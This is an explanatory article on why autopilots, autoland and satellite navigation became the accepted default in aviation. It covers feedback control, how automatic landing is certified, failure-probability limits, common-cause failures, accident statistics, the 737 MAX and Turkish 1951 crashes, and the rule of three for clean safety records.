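# Why machines are the accepted default in autopilot and satellite navigation, and not in moral decisions

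## What do autopilots and satellite navigation decide, and what is left to people?

An autopilot steers an aircraft along a path or to a target that people have set. Satellite navigation, such as the American GPS, uses radio signals from satellites to compute a receiver's position and the time. Airline crews rely on both for most of nearly every flight, and drivers and sailors rely on satellite positions every day. In these tasks the machine is the accepted default, meaning that by custom or by rule it does the work unless someone has a reason to take over. Few machines are the default over trained people in work where a mistake can kill, so aviation is a natural comparison when people argue about handing over other decisions. A sound comparison needs an accurate account of what people handed over, which is less than the word "autopilot" suggests.

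### A loop around a target

The core of an autopilot is a feedback loop. Suppose the crew has selected a heading of 090 degrees, due east, and a gust leaves the aircraft pointing at 080. A sensor measures the heading, and the computer subtracts it from the target to get an error of ten degrees. The computer then moves the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings that roll the aircraft, until the aircraft banks to the right and starts to turn. The sensor keeps measuring the heading, and as the error shrinks, the computer reduces the bank until the error is zero and the wings are level. The loop keeps running so that it can correct for the next gust.

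In the simplest design the bank angle is proportional to the error:

bank = K × (target heading − measured heading)

With K set at 1.5, the autopilot responds to a ten-degree error with 15 degrees of bank. An aircraft's rate of turn is g·tan(bank)/V, where g is the acceleration of gravity and V is the speed, so a jet flying at 230 metres per second starts to turn at about 0.65 degrees per second. The turn slows as the error shrinks, and after about 36 seconds roughly one degree remains. These figures are illustrative. They ignore the time the aircraft takes to roll, and a real autopilot also responds to how fast the error is changing. The Sperry A-3, an autopilot on early B-17 bombers, reacted slowly and often overcorrected. Its successor, the A-5, responded to how fast a deviation was changing as well as to its size, and settled sooner.

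The equation has no term for whether 090 is a good heading. If a pilot selects 190 by mistake, the same loop will turn the aircraft to 190 and hold it there just as accurately.

The idea of an autopilot is almost as old as powered flight. In 1912 the American company Sperry developed a gyroscopic stabiliser, which used spinning wheels as a steady reference and moved the control surfaces whenever the aircraft departed from it. Lawrence Sperry, the founder's son, showed it to a crowd in France on June 18, 1914. He flew past the grandstand with his hands in the air. On the next pass his assistant, Emil Cachin, climbed out onto a wing, and the device corrected for the shift in weight and levelled the aircraft. On the last pass Sperry also climbed out, onto the other wing, leaving the pilot's seat empty.

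Modern airliners combine that loop with other equipment. An autothrottle adjusts engine thrust to hold an airspeed chosen by the crew. It can also hold a fixed thrust, as during take-off, in which case the pitch of the nose controls the speed. The flight management system is a computer that stores the route as a list of positions, called waypoints. It estimates the aircraft's position from motion sensors, ground beacons and satellite signals, and continually sends targets to the autopilot and autothrottle. A flight director displays the same steering commands on the pilot's instruments so that the pilot can follow them by hand.

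Satellite navigation provides a position, but not a destination or a route. A car's navigation unit adds a map and a search for the quickest route, so the driver chooses the destination, the software picks the route, and the driver steers. On an airliner, people choose the route, usually with the help of planning software, and the autopilot steers along it.

### One flight from gate to gate

Before departure, the captain and the airline's dispatcher agree on the route, the fuel and an alternative airport. The crew loads the route into the flight management system and checks it, because the autopilot will follow any error in it. Under *ANNEX V (Part-SPA)*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) rules and guidance for operations that need special approval, crews preparing for the tightest satellite-guided approaches should confirm the order of the waypoints and judge whether the angles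 and distances between them look reasonable. They should fly such an approach only if they can call it up by name from the database, and with one narrow exception they should not alter its path over the ground.

A ground controller gives the taxi route and a pilot steers the aircraft along it. Pilots also steer during take-off, though the autothrottle commonly sets the power, and the captain decides whether to stop if something goes wrong on the runway. A pilot usually switches on the autopilot soon after the aircraft leaves the ground. From then on, when a controller clears the flight to a certain altitude, a pilot repeats the instruction and sets that altitude on a panel, and the autopilot takes the aircraft there and holds it.

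Pilots may cruise for hours without touching the controls, but they still have work to do. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *Authorization of Aircraft and Operators for Flight in Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum* (2019) has them compare the main altimeters with the standby instrument about once an hour. If a line of storms lies ahead, they choose which side to pass, ask the controller for permission and select a new heading. If a passenger falls ill, the captain weighs the nearest airport against one near a better hospital, and the autopilot flies to whichever the crew enters.

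On arrival, controllers set the order of landing and assign the runway. The autopilot can follow a radio beam down towards the runway, but in ordinary weather a pilot usually disconnects the autopilot and lands by hand. In thick fog an automatic landing system, or autoland, can fly the aircraft to touchdown and keep it on the runway's centre line as it slows. A pilot then steers the aircraft to the gate.

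Technical ability alone did not settle which tasks pilots kept. As early as 1947, a US Air Force C-53 transport crossed the Atlantic under automatic control, including take-off and landing, although one crossing could not show that airlines could do the same safely every day.

### Permitted, customary, required

The rules that make a machine the "default" vary in strength. Some merely permit a crew to let the machine do the job, as with automatic landing in clear weather. *AIM DECODED*, a commentary on FAA advice by the flight-training company Angle of Attack, advises pilots who want an automatic landing to confirm that the aircraft and the runway's guidance signals support it, tell the controller, and stay ready to disengage the autopilot. The FAA evaluates the ground equipment for automatic landing only where it has published low-visibility procedures, so crews have more to check at other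 runways.

In other cases, people use the machine by custom. No general rule requires drivers to follow a satellite route, or airline pilots to use the autopilot throughout a climb, but most do. Official advice often reinforces the habit. For example, the FAA recommends that pilots let the automatic system level the aircraft off at a new altitude.

The rules also require the machine in some conditions. Between about 29,000 and 41,000 feet, controllers may keep aircraft only 1,000 feet apart vertically, under what is called reduced vertical separation minimum (RVSM). RVSM began over the North Atlantic in 1997, reached the United States in 2005 and now applies worldwide. It lets more aircraft fly at the heights where they burn least fuel. CustomsMobile's *Appendix G to Part 91*, a copy of the US regulation, requires aircraft entering this airspace to have two independent altitude measurement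 systems and at least one automatic altitude control system. In straight and level flight through calm air, the automatic system must hold the aircraft within 65 feet of its altitude, or 130 feet on some older designs.

The regulation requires the operator to carry this equipment, but the instruction for crews to use it comes from FAA guidance. Under that guidance, automatic altitude control "must be operative and engaged during level cruise", except when turbulence or the need to retrim the aircraft requires disengaging it. The FAA's *Operational Policy/Procedures for Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum (RVSM) in the Domestic U.S*, part of its manual for pilots, requires operators to include the applicable procedures in their training. European law also requires the equipment, but the accompanying EASA guidance is less strict, stating that it "should be" engaged.

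A pilot who loses automatic altitude control reports "Unable RVSM due equipment". Under the FAA manual, the controller then gives the aircraft 2,000 feet of vertical separation, or enough horizontal distance, and normally clears it out of the airspace. Even if the pilot can hold an altitude by hand, the rules do not treat hand-flying as an equal substitute at the closer spacing. The 65-foot tolerance applies only in calm conditions, and in turbulence the guidance lets the crew disconnect the system, which is otherwise required. If the weather pushes the aircraft about 200 feet off its altitude, the pilot must tell the controller.

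Landing in very low visibility is the other clear case. The rules for it use two measures, runway visual range (the distance a pilot can see along the runway) and decision height. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.101 Applicability* defines decision height as the height by which the crew must start to climb away unless they have adequate visual reference and are satisfied with the aircraft's position and path. A standard instrument approach, Category I, has a decision height of 200 feet, and a pilot may fly it by hand. Category II goes down to 100 feet. For certain fast-landing aircraft, the European Category II minimum is 350 metres of visual range, or 300 metres if the crew uses autoland or approved head-up guidance all the way to touchdown.

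Category III covers everything lower. Under the EASA minima, the visual range may fall to 175 metres with a decision height of 50 to 99 feet, and to 75 metres with the most capable equipment for steering along the runway. An airliner landing at 140 knots covers 75 metres in about a second. Some of these operations have no decision height, so the crew may continue to landing without first seeing the runway.

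No airline may do this on its own judgement. It needs the regulator's approval, and in Britain the CAA's *AMC4 SPA.LVO.105(c) Specific approval criteria*, guidance from the Civil Aviation Authority, calls for at least two pilots and a certified system that the aircraft's flight manual identifies. In a notice on such operations the FAA (2017) listed the eligible landing systems:

- a certified head-up display, which projects guidance onto a glass panel in the pilot's line of sight while the pilot flies by hand;
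- fail-passive autoland, which after a fault leaves the aircraft under control for the pilot to take over;
- fail-operational autoland, which can complete the landing despite a fault.

Airlines use autoland in these conditions, according to AOPA's *On Instruments* (2019), a column from the American pilots' association. The rules require machine guidance good enough to reach the runway, but either a computer or a trained pilot may follow it. Similarly, on satellite-guided approaches where the permitted error is below 0.3 nautical miles or the path includes certain curved segments, crews should use either the autopilot or the flight director.

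### The captain's authority

One pilot remains in command of a flight even when equipment does most of the steering. eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, the online text of the US regulation, makes that pilot directly responsible for the aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation. In an emergency that calls for immediate action, the pilot may depart from any rule in the same part of the regulations, as far as the emergency demands. That part includes the appendix on reduced vertical separation, so the pilot may depart even from the default it requires. The pilot must then send a written report if the FAA asks for one. A separate rule for airlines, in the 2013 edition from GPO, the US government's printing office, makes the pilot in command responsible for the safety of passengers, crew, cargo and aeroplane during flight.

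Reporting rules give some reason to doubt the popular explanation for why passengers and regulators accept this arrangement, which is that people trust these machines because their record is perfect. American operators must report every altitude error of 300 feet or more, whether the equipment or the crew caused it, and European operators must do so within 72 hours. These duties would be pointless if such errors never occurred. Even if the record were perfect, it might not be the reason people trust the machines.

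## How is an automatic landing system shown to be safe enough?

Engineers developed automatic landing for airliners because of fog. In clear weather, a pilot judges height, speed and drift from the view outside. In fog, that view may shrink to a few blurred lights, which pilots easily misread, especially if they are also trying to fly on instruments. British European Airways (BEA) had several accidents of this kind after the Second World War, and fog could close Heathrow, its home airport, for days.

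The British government formed the Blind Landing Experimental Unit in 1945 and 1946 to work on the problem. *Automatic Blind Landing* (Taylor, 1945) explained the unit's reasoning. With the radio beams of the time, a skilful pilot could bring an aircraft down to 200 or 250 feet, about 1,200 yards from touchdown, but then had to see the ground. Radio techniques could not supply enough detail for an artificial picture of the runway, so a pilot landing blind had to combine readings from gyroscopes and radio signals and move the controls accordingly. Taylor thought it a logical step to let electrical equipment combine the readings, but wrote that whether a "black box" obeying fixed laws could replace the pilot "remains to be seen".

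The first results were not accurate enough for landing. Across a hundred recorded automatic approaches, the aircraft was on average 21 yards (19 metres) from the runway's centre line, and the edge of a 45-metre runway is only 22.5 metres from that line. The radio beam and the control of the aircraft contributed about equally to the error, so the unit had to improve both. It laid magnetic cables along the runway for sideways guidance and developed a radio altimeter that could detect height differences of two feet near the ground. By October 1958 it had made more than 2,000 fully automatic landings. In *Blind Landing*, Charnley, the unit's superintendent, reported that the system landed much more precisely than pilots did.

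Airline passengers had to wait for automatic landing. In the 1963 article *Fog Landings for Airliners*, Stewart described one of the unit's Varsity aircraft landing automatically at London Airport while fog had stopped the airlines, and complained that ordinary users had gained very little from all the talk. One obstacle was that Charnley's system had a single channel (one chain of sensors, computer and actuators), so one broken part could leave the aircraft without control close to the ground. An airline needed evidence about what would happen after such a failure.

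BEA introduced automatic landing in stages. According to *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965), a news item in an aviation journal, a BEA Trident carrying 80 passengers made the first "Autoflare" landing on a scheduled service at Heathrow on June 10, 1965. The autopilot controlled only the pitch of the nose, and a pilot still kept the aircraft in line with the runway, although popular histories call this the first automatic landing with passengers. In 1972, the Trident was approved to land in Category III conditions, the lowest visibility.

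### From the radio beam to the runway

In *Recent Progress in All-Weather Landing Techniques*, McManus summarised the unit's early finding that an extended standard autopilot, a radio altimeter and an autothrottle are enough to land an aircraft. The feedback loop is the same kind that holds a heading, but the error it corrects is the distance from a radio beam.

The beams come from the instrument landing system, a set of transmitters beside the runway. One, the localizer, sends two overlapping signals, one aimed slightly left of the centre line and the other slightly right. A receiver on the aircraft compares them, and when the signals are equally strong, the aircraft is in line with the runway. The glideslope transmitter does the same for the vertical path, which usually slopes down at three degrees. An aircraft following that path at 140 knots descends about 12 feet a second.

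The glideslope leads straight to the ground, and an airliner that followed it all the way would hit the runway hard. For the last part of the descent, the autopilot instead uses a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing a signal off the ground. At about 50 feet the autopilot starts the flare, raising the nose to slow the descent, and the autothrottle reduces the engines to idle.

Taylor gave a simple rule for the flare. The autopilot controls the aircraft so that

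H + k × dH/dt = 0

where H is the height, dH/dt is the rate at which it changes, and k is a constant time. The rate of descent therefore has to equal H/k. The unit got its best results with k at about 4.5 seconds. At 45 feet the aircraft should then be descending at 10 feet per second, and at 9 feet it should be descending at 2 feet per second, which the unit considered safe for touchdown. Pilots landing by eye followed a curve of the same shape, but with k nearer 1.5 seconds, so they levelled out later and more sharply. An aircraft that obeyed the rule to the end would never quite reach the runway, so designers add a small constant rate of descent.

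In a crosswind, the aircraft approaches with its nose pointing partly into the wind. Just before touchdown, the system swings the nose into line with the runway. During the roll-out, it steers the aircraft along the centre line as the aircraft slows. The localizer's signal can still guide the aircraft at this stage because the transmitter stands beyond the far end of the runway.

An automatic landing depends on signals that other aircraft can disturb. In September 2025 a Boeing 767 freighter was making a practice automatic landing approach at Sydney when its autopilot pitched the nose down and took it below the glideslope. The ATSB, Australia's accident investigator, attributes this to signal interference from taxiing aircraft in *767 freighter descended below glideslope after signal interference from taxiing aircraft* (2026). In low visibility, controllers keep aircraft and vehicles away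 from the transmitters, but in good weather they may not. At Munich in 2011 the crew of a Boeing 777 chose an automatic landing without that protection. Another aircraft taking off ahead disturbed the localizer signal, the 777 veered left just before touchdown, and the pilots could not keep it on the runway, according to the German findings quoted in AeroInside's *Singapore B773 at Munich on Nov 3rd 2011, runway excursion* (2018). In such cases the autopilot is correctly following a distorted beam. Approval of an automatic landing system therefore covers stated conditions on the ground as well as the equipment on the aircraft.

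### Touching down in the right place

The manufacturer must first show that a fault-free system lands the aircraft where it should. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) sets the limits. The aircraft should touch down between 60 and 823 metres past the start of the runway. Its outer wheels should stay within 21 metres of the centre line, which keeps them at least 1.5 metres from the edge of a 45-metre-wide runway. The landing load should not exceed the structural limit.

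For each of these limits, EASA accepts a chance of about one in a million (10⁻⁶) per landing that the aircraft will exceed it, averaged over the expected mix of winds, weights, flap settings, radio beam errors and equipment tolerances. The manufacturer must also hold one variable at its worst value while the others vary as usual. For that test, the acceptable probability rises to one in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) and the far limit moves out to 914 metres. Both probabilities are ten times lower for a bank so steep that a wingtip, engine or propeller would strike the ground before the wheels.

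The second test identifies systems that are safe on average but dangerous in particular conditions, such as strong crosswinds, which are too rare to affect the average much. An aircraft can also exceed a limit without crashing. For example, one that touches down 59 metres past the threshold fails the test even though it has landed on the runway.

A rough calculation shows how precise the system must be. Suppose touchdown points follow a bell curve centred midway between 60 and 823 metres, about 381 metres from either limit. For touchdowns to fall beyond a given limit only about once in a million landings, that limit must be at least 4.75 standard deviations from the centre, so the standard deviation can be no more than about 80 metres. An aircraft at 140 knots covers that distance in just over a second.

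No manufacturer can fly millions of test landings, so most of the landings in the analysis are simulated. For each one, the computer picks random values for conditions such as wind, aircraft weight and beam error, and records where the aircraft touches down. Manufacturers then check the simulation against real landings, and EASA notes that they have typically flown about 100. These are too few to establish a rate of one in a million, but they can show that the simulated aircraft behaves like the real one. The estimate for rare events then depends on how well the models of wind and turbulence represent the weather.

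EASA limits how far a manufacturer can rely on those models. Test flights should include the strongest steady wind for which the manufacturer wants approval. If that wind does not occur, EASA may accept at least four landings in 80% of it or more, provided they show comfortable margins and match the simulation. For airports at high altitude, a manufacturer that wants approval up to 8,000 feet must fly tests at 5,000 feet or higher and may simulate the rest. At 11,000 feet, it gets no credit for simulation. Test crews should also deliberately make likely mistakes during some landings, such as approaching 10 knots too fast.

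The ground before the runway matters too, because a radio altimeter measures height above whatever is underneath. EASA gives the example of a sea wall that rises six metres, 60 metres before the runway. An aircraft crossing it would seem to lose 20 feet of height at once, and a poorly designed system could start its flare at the wrong moment.

Flight tests can also reveal problems that simulation has missed. In *Autoland Development for the VC10*, Lumsden, who had been a scientist at the unit, described the work on a long-range British airliner. The programme was going well until the third aircraft, nominally the same as the other two, floated in the flare and touched down far along the runway. The manufacturers reprogrammed the flare computer to cope with larger differences between individual aircraft, and tested it again the next winter. The VC10 was eventually approved for winds of up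 to 25 knots, which included more than 98% of the winds at Heathrow. During certification, it had landed successfully in crosswinds of 28 knots.

The results of these tests become operating limits in the aircraft's flight manual. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* sets the American criteria, and manufacturers may use equivalent European ones where the FAA and its European counterpart have agreed on them.

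EASA's *CS-AWO Issue 2* requires automatic landing to be at least as safe as manual landing. The requirement applies to the risk of each automatic landing, so a manufacturer may not justify a more dangerous system by arguing that crews will seldom use it. For example, if an airline makes one landing in a hundred automatically, a system a hundred times as dangerous as a pilot would only about double the airline's overall landing risk, but it would still fail the requirement.

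### Surviving a fault

Precise landings provide little evidence of what happens when a part breaks at 50 feet. Regulators therefore examine how a system fails, and use what they find to set the minimum visibility pilots need for landing.

Under EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022), a fail-passive landing system must automatically detect all but the rarest faults and neutralise them before they noticeably disturb the aircraft's path or attitude. It may then disconnect. Below the decision height, it may lose the ability to land no more than once in 1,000 approaches. That rate is high for such a critical moment, and it is tolerable only because a pilot can take over. The manufacturer must demonstrate that, after such a failure, a pilot of ordinary skill can land by hand or climb away from any point down to touchdown. Manufacturers typically test the climb in about ten flights, with simulator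 work where necessary.

A fail-operational system must be able to finish the landing after a first fault and still behave as a fail-passive system. If it loses its spare capacity above a height called the alert height, the crew abandons the approach. Below that height, the landing continues. Total loss of the system below the alert height must be "extremely remote", which the FAA defines as one in ten million flight hours or less. In *Manual landings in Category 3 conditions*, Brown and Gurney noted that regulators and airlines had generally accepted that landing with less than 400 metres of visual range required automatic equipment of this kind. Brown and Gurney thought it was time to reconsider the question.

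The Trident had three channels running side by side. If one gave a different command from the other two, they overrode it and the system disconnected it. With only two channels, a disagreement shows that there is a fault, but not which channel has it. The VC10's designers solved that by giving each of its two autopilots its own monitoring equipment. If the first developed a fault, it disconnected and the second took over. The designers chose this arrangement to meet a British requirement that the risk of a fatal accident in an automatic landing be less than one in ten million.

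Lumsden reported that, in practice, the second autopilot was often slightly out of sync with the first, and the jolt at the changeover made it disconnect too. Both the VC10 and the Trident also suffered from "nuisance disconnects", in which the monitoring shut down equipment that was working. Engineers made many changes, but the VC10's rate of nuisance disconnects never became low enough for Category III. British Airways, the successor to the VC10's operator, gave up on the aircraft's automatic landing system in 1973, partly because its routes rarely needed it. A sensitive monitor protects against wrong commands, but a false alarm in thick fog can take away the guidance the crew needs.

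### Where one in a billion comes from

For the aircraft as a whole, regulators rank failure conditions by their effects and require the more severe ones to be rarer. The categories below come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance on showing that aircraft systems are safe.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Must be at least this rare | Average probability per flight hour |
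|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or a little more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly some injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion or less |

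The last figure goes back to the certification of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one in a million flight hours. They estimated that roughly a tenth of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems, and concluded that such accidents should happen less than once in ten million hours. Adding up the probability of every possible system failure to check this total proved impractical. The regulators assumed instead that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

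1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

All three inputs are round numbers, and the last, the number of catastrophic failure conditions, was chosen for convenience. An aircraft with 500 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have a combined risk of one in two million hours, five times what the regulators intended. The FAA keeps the one-in-a-billion limit because aircraft designed under the whole set of rules have had an acceptable record in service. It states that the figures are not accident-rate goals or expectations. It also does not accept the calculation alone as proof, so a calculated one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Data on component failures are imprecise, so a result of three in a billion may still count as "on the order of" one in a billion.

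A separate rule forbids any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. A manufacturer therefore cannot comply by fitting one extremely reliable part. The FAA makes an exception for failures that any experienced person would agree will not occur, but it forbids using probability calculations to identify them.

The FAA applies the limit to the automatic landing itself, as a probability per flight. The system does its most critical work in the last minute or so of a flight that may last ten hours, and averaging the risk over all ten would make it look far smaller. Manufacturers seeking approval for Category III weather should also normally assume that the aircraft will meet it, rather than multiply the risk by the small chance of fog.

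A standby channel can fail without anyone noticing until the main channel fails too, so the safety analysis treats hidden faults separately. In the FAA's example, if the chance that the standby has already failed is one in 1,000, the main channel must fail no more than about once in a million hours, because the two probabilities multiply to one in a billion. This is why landing systems test themselves and some maintenance checks are compulsory.

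### When two channels share a weakness

Multiplying probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose an aircraft makes one-hour flights, and each of its two landing channels fails once in 10,000 of them. If the failures have nothing to do with each other, both channels will fail on the same flight once in 100 million flights:

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

If 1% of failures come from a cause that affects both channels, such as a fault in a shared power supply, both channels will fail together from that cause once in 10,000 × 100 flights, or once in a million. The pair then fails about a hundred times as often as in the first calculation, and the shared cause accounts for nearly all of the risk.

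A third channel with the same weakness barely helps. It cuts the chance that every channel fails independently to one in a trillion, but the shared cause still disables all three about once in a million flights. To reach one in a billion, engineers would have to reduce the proportion of failures that affect every channel from one in 100 to one in 100,000, which is much harder than adding more equipment.

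Much of a safety assessment consists of looking for common causes, meaning single events or faults that could make several parts fail together. If a manufacturer cannot show that failures are independent, the FAA treats them as a single failure, and it does not allow a single failure to be catastrophic. Engineers check each zone of the aircraft for parts that one leak or fire could reach together. They also study outside events such as lightning, bird strikes and burst tyres. They look for one sensor feeding several systems, a problem that became notorious after the two 737 MAX crashes, and for mistakes in design or maintenance that would affect every copy of a system. To guard against common causes, the VC10's designers gave its two channels separate power supplies and separate circuits from the pilots' control panel.

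Software is the hardest common cause of failure to remove. If three computers run the same program, an error in the program will cause all three to make the same mistake at the same moment, and a vote between them will not detect it. Programs do not wear out at a measurable rate as valves and wires do, so engineers have no failure rate to put into the calculation. They also cannot test every case, because a complex system has too many possible states.

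The FAA accepts what it calls development assurance instead. Engineers must write down what the system is required to do, check that the requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the finished design meets them. The usual standard for software is DO-178, which the aviation industry wrote. It sorts software into five levels by how much harm an error could do, with the most evidence required at the top level. Engineers must be able to trace every requirement to code and tests, and all code must have a reason to be there. When a decision in the program depends on several conditions, the tests must show that each one can change the outcome by itself. For instance, if the autopilot should disconnect when either of two sensors fails, testing with both failed is not enough. The method relies on people being able to state the requirements and trace them through the code, which is a large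 part of why software that learns from examples is hard to certify.

This process gives good reason to expect few errors, but it does not measure how many remain. If a requirement is wrong, code that correctly implements it will also behave wrongly. Using different programs in different channels can help, but separate teams working from the same faulty requirement may still produce the same fault.

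The FAA also does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability that a crew or a mechanic will make an error. Instead, specialists review whether pilots will recognise a warning and have time to act on it, sometimes using simulator or flight tests. If the warning is recognisable and the response does not overload the crew, the analysis may assume that the pilots respond correctly. A calculated risk of one in a billion can therefore rest partly on a judgement about how pilots will react in the few seconds after a warning. The 2024 guidance also carries out Congress's instruction that manufacturers clearly document failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them.

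## How perfect is the record, and how much can it prove?

Airline accidents are rare. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Eight were fatal, and 394 people on board died. From 2021 to 2025 there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, compared with one for every 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016. At the recent rate, a person who took one flight a day could expect to fly for about 15,000 years before being on a flight with a fatal accident.

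That record is very good but not perfect, and the autopilot is only one reason for it, along with the aircraft, crews, controllers, mechanics and airports. Even a perfect record would prove less than most people expect about failures that should happen no more than once in a billion hours.

### What an accident rate measures

Other organisations publish different figures for the same year because they count different things. IATA includes an accident only if someone died or the damage was expensive. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, covers scheduled flights by aeroplanes of more than 5.7 tonnes. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) covers only jets of more than about 27 tonnes built outside Russia and China. Its 36 accidents in 33.1 million departures come to about 1.1 per million, though Boeing gives no rate for the year.

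| 2025 figures from | Accidents | Per million flights | Fatal accidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IATA | 51 | 1.32 | 8 | 394 on board |
| ICAO | 85 | 2.2 | 4 | 387 |
| Boeing | 36 | 1.1 | 3 | 67 on board, 16 others |

Boeing's death toll is so much lower mainly because it omits Air India 171, the deadliest crash of the year, which killed 241 people on board. Boeing excludes crashes officially classified as "unknown or undetermined", as this one still was when Boeing published. Between 2024 and 2025, fatal accidents rose from seven to eight in IATA's figures but fell from ten to four in ICAO's. Airbus cautions in *Traffic and Accidents in 2025* that a single year may not reflect the long-term trend, and uses ten-year averages instead.

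None of these figures is an accident rate for autopilots. IATA lists tail strikes, landing gear problems, runway excursions and damage on the ground as the most common accidents of 2025, and found that airport facilities contributed to 16% of all accidents that year. Boeing's list for the year includes a parked jet hit by a vehicle in Munich, a collision with swans near London, and a cargo aircraft that lost an engine on take-off in Louisville. Only one of the 36 entries mentions an autopilot. In that case, a United Airlines 787 strayed from its cruising altitude after the autopilot disconnected, and one person was seriously injured. Boeing does not say why the autopilot disconnected.

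Large differences between regions also suggest that safety depends heavily on factors other than the machine. In IATA's five-year averages, airlines based in Africa had 5.37 jet accidents per million flights, almost 40 times the rate of 0.14 for airlines based in North Asia. Some African fleets are older, but jet autopilots differ too little around the world to explain a gap of that size.

Comparing phases of flight can't isolate the autopilot's effect on safety. The autopilot flies nearly all of the cruise, and pilots make most landings by hand. In Boeing's figures for 2016 to 2025, cruise took up 57% of the time on a typical short flight but accounted for 10% of fatal accidents, while landing took up 1% of the time and accounted for 35%. Fatal accidents were therefore roughly 200 times as common per minute of landing as per minute of cruise. But landing would be more dangerous than cruise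 whoever did the steering, because the aircraft is slow and close to the ground, with little room to correct a mistake.

A complete safety record for autopilots would need the hours flown with one engaged, the number of faults in that time, and the number of faults that crews caught. The last figure matters because when a pilot takes over from a failing autopilot and prevents an accident, the fault doesn't appear in accident statistics. Those statistics do include accidents in which the autopilot disconnected as designed and the crew then lost control, as on Air France 447 in 2009. Investigators could determine the autopilot's role in many of these cases, but IATA found that only 63% of investigations into accidents from 2019 to 2023 had produced reports that met international obligations.

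### The 737 MAX

Automation has contributed to crashes, most famously the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack, when the wings met the air at a steep angle, the engines tended to push the nose up further. To counter this, Boeing added a control function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

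MCAS was not the autopilot and operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. Pilots did not set a target for it, and most did not know it existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals with the FAA's agreement.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS would push the nose down for up to about ten seconds. A pilot could stop it with the trim switches on the control column, which also move the stabiliser. If the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS would start again, and it could repeat this without limit.

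On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Bali to Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. A repair shop had miscalibrated it, and the airline's mechanics had not caught the error. MCAS pushed the nose down several times before the crew, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, cut the electrical power to the stabiliser. They reached Jakarta but left important details out of their report to the mechanics. The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times and then handed the controls to the first officer, who made smaller corrections. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

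Boeing and the FAA then reminded pilots of the procedure for cutting the power to the stabiliser. On March 10, 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines 302 followed it when one of their sensors failed just after take-off. They then had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, but the engines were still at take-off thrust, and the plane was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail kept them from turning the wheel. They apparently switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

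The design depended on Boeing's assumption that a crew would recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and respond correctly within about four seconds. On that basis, Boeing classed such a failure in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic" on the FAA's scale, so the ban on single failures with catastrophic effects did not apply. When Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator, it moved the stabiliser but left out the other effects of a bad sensor. The Lion Air and Ethiopian pilots also had to deal with a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings. In an earlier simulator session, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had judged the result catastrophic.

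The FAA's oversight also failed. The agency had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Late in development, Boeing raised the limit on each MCAS movement of the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but some of the FAA specialists responsible for the review never learned of the change. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

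Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide after the second crash, and the FAA let it return in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and cannot push the nose down further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column. Boeing could have made all three changes with the technology available when it designed the aircraft.

### Turkish Airlines 1951

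Equipment that works alongside the autopilot contributed directly to an earlier crash. On February 25, 2009, a Turkish Airlines 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam at about 2,000 feet when its left radio altimeter gave a height of minus eight feet. The autothrottle used that altimeter, so it cut the engines to idle, as it normally does just before touchdown. The autopilot used the right-hand altimeter, which was working, and kept raising the nose to stay on the glideslope. The aircraft lost speed for more than a minute and a half before a stall warning sounded at about 460 feet, too low for the pilots to recover. Nine of the 135 people on board died.

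The Dutch investigators blamed more than the altimeter. Controllers had brought the aircraft in so that it had to descend onto the glideslope from above, which made idle thrust look normal at first. The crew ran their landing checklist late and did not watch the speed. Airlines and Boeing already knew these altimeters sometimes gave false readings, but had not treated this as a safety threat. As with the MAX, one false measurement was enough to start the accident, and the crew did not provide the protection the designers had counted on.

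### The rule of three

The 737 MAX entered service in May 2017 and flew for 17 months without a fatal accident, but that record was not enough to prove statistically that the plane was safe.

Suppose a system has the same small chance p of failing on every trial, and one trial does not affect another. The chance of getting through n trials with no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

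(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the answer is

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. The true rate may be far lower, but the clean record alone is not enough to establish that.

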